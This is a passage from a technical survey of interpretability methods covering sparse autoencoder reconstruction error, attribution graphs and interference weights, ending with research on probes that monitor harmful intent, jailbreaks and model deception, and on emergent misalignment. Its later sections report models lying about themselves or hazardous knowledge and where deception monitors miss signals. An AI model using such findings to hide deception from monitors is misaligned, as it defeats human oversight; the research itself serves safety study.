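The matrix B did more than undo shrinkage. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, so part of the error points along x. If B predicted only that part, its prediction would have a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with x, but the similarity was about 0.5.

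When a small SAE reconstructed a token badly, a larger SAE usually did too.

### Three tests of the two parts

To test whether linear and nonlinear error differ, Engels and colleagues first tried to predict the length of each from the activation. Their predictions were notably better for the linear error, which suggests that it contains more of the missing sparse features.

They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a layer-20 SAE for Gemma 2 9B, chosen so that the linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. The new SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error. The latents trained on the linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, so the nonlinear error may still contain some features that an SAE can learn.

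Finally, the team tested how each part of the error affects Gemma's predictions. Replacing x with x̂ raises the loss, so they added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to x̂ and measured how much of that increase disappeared. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error perhaps had a slightly larger effect.

In the example with two parts of 10% each, suppose that using x̂ alone raises the loss by 0.2. Adding back either part would lower the loss by about 0.1. If later layers did not use the nonlinear error, adding it back would have no effect. These drops in loss are therefore good evidence that neither part is noise, in the sense of something that doesn't affect the model's output.

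It doesn't follow that the model stores information in both parts. An SAE can also put something into x̂ that was never in the activation. The error then contains the same thing with the opposite sign, and adding it back repairs damage that the SAE caused. Engels and colleagues therefore distinguish three possible sources of error:

error = absent features + dense component + error introduced by the SAE

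The dense component is whatever does not fit into a few directions, such as Gaussian noise or features with a nonlinear structure. The team suspects that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE.

To check this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations and passed them through the SAE again, adding known amounts of noise before or after. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions closely enough.

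If the nonlinear error does come from the SAE, a better encoder might remove it. The team kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search procedure that chooses the active latents and their strengths for each activation. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the nonlinear error, although the directions themselves could still be wrong. Newer encoders, such as the one with a learned activation function in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), can reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but their gains could also come mostly from reducing the linear error.

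### Comparison with random perturbations

Another way to judge the error is to compare it with a random change of the same length. In early 2024, researchers found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction, and the errors came to be known as pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that the result depends on how the random direction is chosen.

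The original comparison used isotropic perturbations, for which every direction is equally likely, but activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose activations have 768 coordinates and the model reacts to changes in only ten directions. An isotropic perturbation of length 10 has on average 10/768 of its squared length in those directions, so its effective length is about 1.1. An error of the same length that lies entirely in those ten directions would do far more damage, only because of its direction.

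An earlier baseline, intended to be fairer, moved each activation x towards another activation, along x_other − x. That direction contains −x, so moving along it also removes part of what the model computed for the current token. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, x₁ − x₂. They tried both real activations and random vectors with a matching covariance.

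Most of the gap disappeared with these baselines, in a test on about two million tokens. In layer 6 of GPT-2, SAE errors changed the predictions about as much as the covariance-matched perturbations did. Differences remained in other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain them.

Compared with the new baseline, SAE errors look ordinary but not harmless. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of the model's own features. An error that does as much damage as such a mixture substantially changes what the model has computed.

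*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found little that was pathological in SAE reconstructions. Moving an activation towards a second activation had almost the same effect as moving it towards the second one's reconstruction. The distance at which the output changed most sharply shifted slightly but consistently when the target was a reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost some information.

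### Small errors with large effects

Errors of the same length can have very different effects. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) perturbed the outputs of MLP blocks in several language models and found that the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the perturbation. The proportional effect that Engels and colleagues measured is an average over many tokens at one layer, so it does not show the error's effect on a particular prompt.

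End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, can make large reconstruction errors that have little effect on that output. Lee and Heimersheim found that these errors hardly affected GPT-2's predictions up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two activations in the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average.

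Ordinary training can also use latents for directions that hardly matter. In one case the survey describes, the direction with the most variance had no function after the first position of a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents to represent it, while an end-to-end SAE used two.

In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that the survey reviews, a component with only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector had most of the effect on the model's output. When the researchers swapped this component for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining 93–94% did so in only 5%. The experiment did not test whether SAEs reconstruct the small component, but it shows that an SAE could explain 90% of the variance and still miss the component with the most effect on the output.

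Better reconstruction may also do little to help researchers predict behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of individual latents predict their combined effect in six SAEs at the same place in Gemma 3 1B. The SAEs' unexplained variance had correlations of only −0.01 to −0.11 with how often the predicted effect had the wrong sign.

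### Dictionaries for one domain

If linear error consists largely of features missing from the dictionary, it should shrink when the dictionary's latents are devoted to the subject of the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (*Resurrecting the Salmon*, 2025) tested this with medical text. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical exam and research questions, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text.

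The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general SAEs and did less damage to the model's predictions. Some of their latents responded to specific topics, such as infectious mononucleosis or fractures of the femur, while examples from a Gemma Scope SAE included latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". A linear map could also predict less of the medical SAEs' remaining error, as we would expect if the general SAEs lacked many medical features.

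Specialised training seems to reduce linear error, but there is no good evidence here that it reduces nonlinear error. O'Neill and colleagues describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller, but they also report that it makes up a higher share of variance. They define this as a share of the activation's variance, not the error's. Suppose a general SAE leaves 30% of that variance unexplained, including 12 percentage points of nonlinear error, and a medical SAE leaves 15%, including 14 points of nonlinear error. The total error has halved, but the nonlinear error has grown.

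A dictionary can also miss structure in text unlike its training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) found that SAEs trained on web text left useful structure in the error on computer code. The clearest cases involved latents that responded to spaces and line breaks in code, but to formatting or byte-level information in web text. The paper also derives that training can permanently leave a feature in the error if the feature varies widely while the existing latents are off. Roughly, this is because a latent could only take on the feature by firing on many more tokens, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

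One could also train a second SAE on the reconstruction error, as *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) does in audits that compare a new model with a panel of others. A shared dictionary reconstructs what it can of the new model's activations, and the second SAE learns from the rest. This gives the auditor a list of latents instead of a single number for the error, but the auditor has to find and test an explanation for each latent.

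Such a list would still be incomplete. If we apply the results of Engels and colleagues to the example with 10% linear and 10% nonlinear error, new SAEs for the two parts would leave 5.4% and 5.9% of the activation's variance unexplained, which together is more than half of the original error.

### Features that are not sparse directions

Some of the error may persist because each SAE latent has a single direction, while a model can represent a quantity in two or more dimensions. The survey describes circular representations of the days of the week in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a curved representation that another model uses to count characters.

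Consider a quantity that can take any position on a circle of radius 1. Suppose an SAE covers it with n evenly spaced directions and may use only one latent at a time. The best it can do is to choose the nearest direction and the right strength, which leaves an average squared error of

1/2 − (n / 4π) sin(2π / n)

The error is 6.4% of the squared radius with seven latents and 0.4% with 28. If the SAE can use two latents at a time, four latents pointing up, down, left and right are enough to reconstruct every position exactly. Curved features can therefore use up many latents and leave some error in a small dictionary, but they do not explain error that remains however many latents one adds. The survey reaches the same conclusion.

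A dense component is a better candidate explanation for the floor. Suppose part of the activation is spread evenly over 3,000 perpendicular directions. Sixty fixed directions would capture 2% of that part. An SAE can capture more by choosing the best 60 from a large dictionary, but the slow improvement on Gaussian data suggests that enlarging the dictionary would help very little.

Engels and colleagues propose giving SAEs a separate, always-active channel that covers a limited number of directions. This would suit the subspace of dense latents that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found in Gemma, where a few signals are present on most tokens, but it would not capture a component spread over thousands of directions.

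### Errors that contain steps of a computation

An SAE takes in the activations of one layer, while a model may build up a feature over several. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that this contributes to the error, since the outputs of SAEs for earlier parts of the network predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20.

An AI Safety Camp project, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, tested Gemma 2 2B on completing sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The researchers replaced the SAE errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. The model's preference for the correct verb fell to 0.13, where 1 means that the preference is intact. With the errors still averaged, they then restored about 25 latents in layer 18 or 19 to their normal values, and the score rose to around 0.8.

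Much of the damage therefore passed through a few latents that the model could not compute properly without the errors from earlier layers. The researchers suggest that those errors contain unfinished versions of features, spread over several layers, which no single-layer SAE picks up. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the errors contain ordinary features the SAEs missed. The results are preliminary and cover only sentences on which the model was already confident, about a third of the dataset.

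A commenter also suggested that, if only the nonlinear error matters here, keeping it might simply stop the SAEs from giving later layers unnatural inputs. One of the researchers replied that inserting the errors from a sentence with the other grammatical number pushed the model towards the other verb form. That is hard to explain if the errors contain nothing about the sentence. Replacing the linear and nonlinear errors separately would show which contains the information about the subject.

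## Error nodes and pruning in attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces a model's computation from the prompt to one output token. Missing steps cause the most trouble in this kind of tracing, but the graph's error nodes at least show where the explanation stops.

### How researchers build a graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model by replacing the outputs of the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder's predictions of them. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

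Researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation multipliers at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt.

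Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A_st = a_s · w_st

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t. A latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. If a latent for Texas receives 7 from latents for Dallas and 3 from error nodes, 30% of its input has no explanation. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trail ends there.

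### Scores and pruning thresholds

To find out which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs sum to one. This gives a matrix M. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes, which represent unexplained computation. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes.

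Suppose the output receives 60% of its input from one latent and 40% from an error node, and the latent receives half its input from a token and half from another error node. Then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the influence leads back to the prompt, so the replacement score is 0.30. The completeness score is higher, at (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6 = 0.56, because it also counts partly explained paths.

On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps account for 64% and four for 41%.

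Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together supply about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that supply about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold. They chose these thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable, and call them arbitrary. The table, which counts pruned nodes as errors, shows the effect of the node threshold for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

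| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The pruning procedure ranks nodes individually, so it favours mechanisms concentrated in a few nodes over those spread across many. It will keep one latent that supplies 10% of the influence, but may remove all of a hundred latents that supply 0.1% each, even though their combined influence is the same.

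Some researchers filter even more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces at most 7,500 latents per graph, partly to save memory. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists tokens, active latents and outputs as the nodes of its graphs, but not error nodes. Without error nodes, a reader cannot tell how much of the computation is missing.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are drawn from these successes, and even they explain only a small part of what the model does. When Haiku wrote rhyming poems, the researchers found latents for a planned rhyme in about half of the cases. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right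 latents.

### A refusal with an unknown cause

In April 2025, Anthropic described a refusal by Haiku that attribution graphs only partly explained. A user spelled out "B O M B", told Haiku to put the letters together, and asked how to make one. Haiku refused. The team had expected the same mechanism as for a plainly worded request, where latents for "bomb" and the word "make" together activate latents for making a bomb. Those activate latents for harmful requests, which lead to the refusal.

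In the graph for the spelled-out version, by contrast, the latents for "bomb" fed the harmful-request latents directly, and "make" had little influence. If that was right, changing the verb should not stop the refusal. The team replaced "make" with "detect", and Haiku still refused, as though the user wanted to create explosives. It also refused "How do I detect a B O M B?" but answered the same question with "bomb" spelled normally.

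The graph had therefore led the team to an unexpected behaviour, which they could confirm from Haiku's answers alone. They needed this check because error nodes have no incoming edges. If "make" had acted through something the transcoder missed, that influence would have appeared in the graph as coming from an error node instead of from "make".

The graph did not show why the spelling mattered. One latent for "bomb" promoted several harmful-request latents, but it fired even more strongly on the normally spelled question, which Haiku answered. The other paths back from the early harmful-request latents ended mostly in error nodes. The team speculated that the spaced letters resembled jailbreaks that Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but found no latent for obscured text that would support this.

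A second graph helped explain the refusal's odd wording by tracing the word "creating" in Haiku's answer to the concept of a bomb combined with a tendency to name something harmful. When the team strongly suppressed the refusal latents, Haiku wrote "bomb detection" instead, which matched the question. Haiku had apparently begun to refuse and then named a plausible thing to refuse.

Researchers could look for the cause of the refusal by replacing the errors at the four letters with those from a harmless word spelled out the same way, such as "L A M P". If Haiku then answered the question, the refusal would depend on something in the original errors. Testing one layer at a time could show in which layer it arises.

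This problem is likely to be common in safety research, because jailbreaks often use strange text, which transcoders reconstruct badly. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that using these methods and finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

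### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention can hide a cause without leaving an error node. The graph shows what information a head moved between tokens, but not why the head attended to those tokens. For example, when asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. In the graph, the answer traces back to the letter "B" in the question. The step that picked out 1945 took place in the attention pattern, which was frozen.

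Freezing attention can also change the result of an experiment. In a jailbreak that partly worked, Haiku began to give instructions, then refused at the start of the next sentence, beginning with "However". Lindsey and colleagues set the latents for a new sentence to zero. Haiku mostly still refused, but without the "However", when attention was frozen, and continued to comply when attention could change. The frozen result alone would suggest that these latents affect only the wording of the refusal, but the second result indicates that the refusal itself depends on them.

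Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. Before softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of their two activation vectors, x_q for the current token and x_k for the other, with a fixed matrix W between them. Each vector is a sum of latents' directions plus a bias and an error, so the score is also a sum:

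x_qᵀ W x_k = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W d_j) + terms with a bias or an error

Here f_i and g_j are the latents' activations at the two tokens, and d_i and d_j are their directions. With 100 active latents at each token, the double sum has 10,000 terms, and researchers examine the largest ones. The team also calculated each head's contribution to each edge to see which scores were worth explaining.

In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended more to tokens with latents for a correct answer. The team tested this by suppressing those latents at option B and adding them at another option, which shifted Haiku's choice. The team then tried to trace how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct, but error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens.

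The extension also has drawbacks. It explains each attention score separately, but softmax weights each token relative to the others, so a head may attend to one token because all the others score badly. Kamath and colleagues also had to use SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, because the alternatives they tried accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, influence through the MLP blocks is no longer linear, so an edge may hold only very close to the original prompt.

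Another approach is to simplify the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that most attention links had no effect. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting graphs describe the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

### Whether the graph matches the model

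A local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so its output is no evidence that it works the same way. Testing this requires making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later latents and the influence that the graph predicted. When they made the same small change in both models, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged over further layers.

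*DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to image generators with the same 80% and 98% thresholds. The median rank correlation between the graphs and single ablations in the original model was 0.64 for one generator and 0.57 for another. Such graphs can help researchers choose which experiments to run, but they cannot replace those experiments.

Larger dictionaries shrink the error nodes but don't necessarily make the graph more faithful. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the largest dictionaries seemed slightly less faithful than smaller ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give a possible reason in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block of Gemma 3 4B and corrected the output with a trained linear map. This version reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but stayed closer to the original model's predictions.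 Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's predictions.

They also found that many transcoder latents closely match a single neuron. These latents made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs for most of the 13 transcoders they examined. Single-neuron latents also matched the MLP block's response to small changes in its input much better than other latents did.

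Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only latents that match a neuron correspond stably to something in the MLP. Their counts support this better for small dictionaries. With about 32,000 latents, 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred in a second training run matched a neuron, but with a million latents, only 10,500 of the 22,000 that recurred did. Many of the recurring latents that matched no neuron may still reflect something real in the model, or training may favour them for another reason.

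Building graphs from neurons avoids reconstruction error because the neurons are part of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that these graphs perform as well as SAE-based graphs of the same sparsity. They still need pruning. *ADAG* (2026), for example, keeps only neurons whose attribution exceeds a threshold. The missing part of the explanation is then the discarded neurons, which a researcher can inspect, unlike an error node.

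However, neurons are harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found them about as interpretable as transcoder latents at their highest activations, but less so at lower ones. They also tested, for 1,500 two-word phrases, whether the best latent or neuron fired on the right phrase in the text that activated it most. The best transcoder latent did so in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

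### Connections without a function

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. To learn how latents interact in general, a researcher could instead examine virtual weights, the fixed connections between latents. Each is the dot product of the direction one latent writes and the direction a later latent reads. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights connect latents with no apparent relation.

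Superposition can produce accidental connections between latents. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, but among ten million random directions, the one closest to a given direction has a similarity of about 0.08. A list of a latent's strongest connections therefore tends to include accidental overlaps.

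Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these accidental connections in a small network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The effective weights between features are U = WᵀW. Since the network should copy its input, the ideal U has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With three features in two dimensions, a natural arrangement places their directions 120° apart, which makes every off-diagonal weight −0.5. If two features are both present with strength 1 and b is zero, each comes out as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

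The paper defines interference in two ways. Under the first definition, it is the difference between the observed weight and the weight the model would learn without superposition, which is −0.5 for each off-diagonal weight in the example. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not make the model worse. The −0.5 weights also meet this definition, since removing them would restore both outputs to 1. The two definitions can give different results. If a weight should be 1 but is 0.8, the first counts the −0.2 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real because removing it would make the model worse.

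Discarding small weights is not a reliable filter. In a more realistic version of the toy model, real and interference weights had overlapping sizes. Another option is to use data on which latents fire together. Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight V_st by the average activation of the source s, counting only tokens on which the target t also fires:

V_st · E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

The filter removes connections between latents that never fire together. This eliminates many accidental connections, but also some real ones. If one latent reliably prevents another from firing, the two never fire together, so the filter deletes the connection between them. In Haiku, for example, latents for well-known names suppress latents for being unable to answer. The filter would also delete a connection that matters only for a rare trigger if that trigger is missing from the data.

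A more direct filter removes a connection and measures the effect. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) does this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, expanded into about 331 million virtual weights. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the model's training text. The paper scores each weight by effectiveness, an estimate of how much it changes the predicted probabilities, and by helpfulness, the rise in loss when it is removed.

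Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle range, so no cut-off on effectiveness separates them cleanly. Many weights also help a little. The team estimated that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights (about 8 million) and preserving 99% would take 13.6% (about 45 million). Both counts exceed the number of parameters in the original model. The team suspects that a sparser description will require better units than tokens and transcoder latents.

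Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so they can miss a connection that matters only on unusual prompts. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, because the model gains nothing from them, but are not fully convinced. One hypothesis is that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, researchers who study such attacks need to keep these weights.

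## Safety-relevant signals found outside the usual selection

Interference weights may matter for safety, but so far that is only a hypothesis. There is more direct evidence for a few other signals that a standard analysis would drop or never examine. In this section, an exclusion counts as having hidden something only if it meets three conditions:

- The signal was present in the model.
- The usual procedure dropped it, or ranked it so low that nobody would examine it.
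- Including it would have changed a conclusion about safety, such as whether a model is misaligned, whether a monitor works, or which remedy to try.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's unexplained refusal to answer a question about a spelled-out "B O M B" does not yet meet this standard. Many paths in the graph for this refusal ended in error nodes, but nobody has shown what those errors contained.

### Harmful intent and the reconstruction error

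In 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had also devised the penalty on frequent latents, tested whether SAEs could help monitor a chat model. The monitor had to recognise requests for help with something harmful, even when users disguised them with a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals).

The experiment used linear probes trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, and others came with an instruction that made them innocuous, such as a request about the number of words, so a probe could not succeed by detecting dangerous vocabulary alone. A second test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were not in the training data.

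The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on the new ones.

The team then trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. With a Gemma Scope SAE, performance fell by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. With an SAE the team had trained further on chat conversations, it fell by 0.0024 and 0.039. The team did not name the metric, but the neighbouring results are AUROCs. If these are too, the Gemma Scope probe scored about 0.951 on new prompts and would put about 49 in 1,000 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe trained on x.

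The team also trained sparse probes, which read only a few latents. They expected these to do better on new jailbreaks, because a probe limited to the most relevant concepts is less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The best single latent did worse than the raw probe. Probes with five or more latents came close to the raw probe on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy on new ones.

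Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probes do not test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even if an SAE split every activation into understandable concepts with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a probe on the whole activation. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and its result would reveal little about SAEs in particular. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a clear gap on a task that matters still counted against SAEs because it suggested they had not found the right concepts.

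Marks's objection is weaker against the probes trained on the reconstruction x̂. Like the probes trained on raw activations, they could use every direction of their input, so sparsity in the probe can't explain the gap. The reconstruction had lost or distorted something that helps probes recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Training a probe on the error x − x̂ alone would show more directly what the error contains.

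This case therefore meets the standard, but the consequence is modest. The signal was in the activations, and a study that reads only latents omits the reconstruction error. Someone who built a monitor from the reconstruction would have a good detector on familiar prompts but would overestimate how well it handles new jailbreaks.

### Deception probes

Smith and colleagues noted that Apollo Research, a safety lab, had also found that linear probes for deceptive behaviour performed better on raw activations than on SAE latents. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) later found a much smaller difference. They trained several types of probe on layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, once on raw activations and once on the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE. The training data contained fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, while the tests used four other kinds of lie.

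The table gives AUROCs for two logistic probes, one trained on the original data and the other trained on one half of a test set and tested on the other half. The second probe uses the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive.

| What the model lies about | Original training data: raw | Original training data: SAE | Same test set: raw | Same test set: SAE |
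|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human or an AI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question, in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

With the original training data, both versions of the probe scored close to chance or below it on three of the four tests, so comparing those scores reveals little about what the SAE lost. The last two columns are more informative because the probe was trained on the right kind of lie. It then detected lies almost as well from the latents as from the raw activations. In this setting, there is little sign that the reconstruction error contained a deception signal that the latents lacked.

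The choice of training data mattered far more than the choice between raw activations and latents. In a separate test on Mistral Small 3.1 24B, most probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge, which means they ranked the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the direction learned from simple fabrications is reversed for lies told under safety pressure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes on raw activations and attributed 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. It also found that matching the probe to the type of deception improved AUC by 0.108, while the best single probe for all types improved it by only 0.032.

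SAE latents can keep most of the signal, perhaps partly because models represent deception redundantly. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect deceptive arguments, with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases. They then removed the direction the probe had used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The number of directions they found that encode deception ranged from 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to nearly 100 in two larger models. If a filter removed a few of these directions, a new probe could use the others. But a researcher who inspects only the two or three latents most related to deception would see a small part of the signal.

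Selecting latents by their labels is risky. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it lied strategically about which faction it belonged to. The researchers searched an SAE for latents that an automatic method had labelled as related to deception, and steered the model with them. None of these latents stopped the lying when turned all the way down, so a list of latents with "deception" in their labels may contain none that controls the deception being studied. The experiment doesn't show whether the SAE failed to capture the mechanism or the labels were wrong, so it doesn't establish that a relevant latent existed outside the selection.

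### Latents that became less active

Research on emergent misalignment, the general bad behaviour that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning, provides a clearer case of a low-ranked signal. OpenAI first studied it in GPT-4o, ranking an SAE's two million latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. It found latents for misaligned personas near the top and showed that they helped cause the bad behaviour.

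Ranking latents by increase in activity puts those that lost the most activity at the bottom. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the bottom 1,000. To test whether restoring each latent would repair models that had become misaligned, the researchers added its direction to the residual stream at every token. They always used a strength of 0.4 times the median norm of the unsteered activations. If the added vector is perpendicular to an activation of median norm, it turns the activation by about 22 degrees, a substantial change.

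Steering with several of the 1,000 latents made the misaligned models behave well again. The most effective, which OpenAI calls latent −1, was also the one whose activity had fallen the most. Steering with it brought both the misalignment score and the share of incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models. The other effective latents made answers less coherent, so some of their apparent benefit may have come from damaging the model.

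Latent −1 seems to represent the model's role as an assistant. It fires most strongly on the formatting token just before each of the assistant's replies, where it is also the most active latent. Increasing it made answers clear and practical, while decreasing it made them whimsical. Several of the other effective latents respond to advice or to answers in question-and-answer text.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, steering the original model away from these latents. Many of the latents that best realigned a misaligned model had only a limited ability to misalign the original one, whereas the persona latents could do both. OpenAI therefore describes the persona latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it. There is strong evidence that restoring an assistant latent can suppress misalignment, but only weak evidence that losing one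 causes it. The loss may matter only once something else is pushing the model towards bad behaviour.

This case meets all three conditions. The assistant latents were in the dictionary, the ranking placed them last, and including them changed both the explanation of emergent misalignment and the possible remedies. A developer can now try to restore the assistant latents as well as suppress the persona latents. Omitting the assistant latents would probably not have led an auditor to call a misaligned model safe, because the persona latents already revealed the misalignment.

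Ranking latents by the absolute size of the change would have placed latent −1 near the top, but that alone would not have been enough to find the others. Of the ten most effective latents, six ranked below 200th by loss of activity, one of them 950th. The earlier search for persona latents in Llama and Qwen models examined only 200 latents per layer, and a similar cut-off here would have excluded those six even with losses included. Selecting latents by their labels would also have missed some of the ten, which include latents for sad news, quotations in official announcements and legal or financial jargon.

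### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can also leave a signal in text that has nothing to do with the topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after such training. They ran both versions on the same 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each position j:

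δ_j = (1/N) Σ_i [ h_tuned(i, j) − h_original(i, j) ]

Here N is the number of texts and h(i, j) is the residual-stream vector in the middle layer for text i. The average isolates what fine-tuning added regardless of the text. Suppose the constant part of the difference has length 1, and the part that depends on the text has length 20 and points in unrelated directions. In any single text, the constant part is almost undetectable. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the varying part by a factor of √10,000 = 100, to about 0.2, while the constant part keeps its length of 1.

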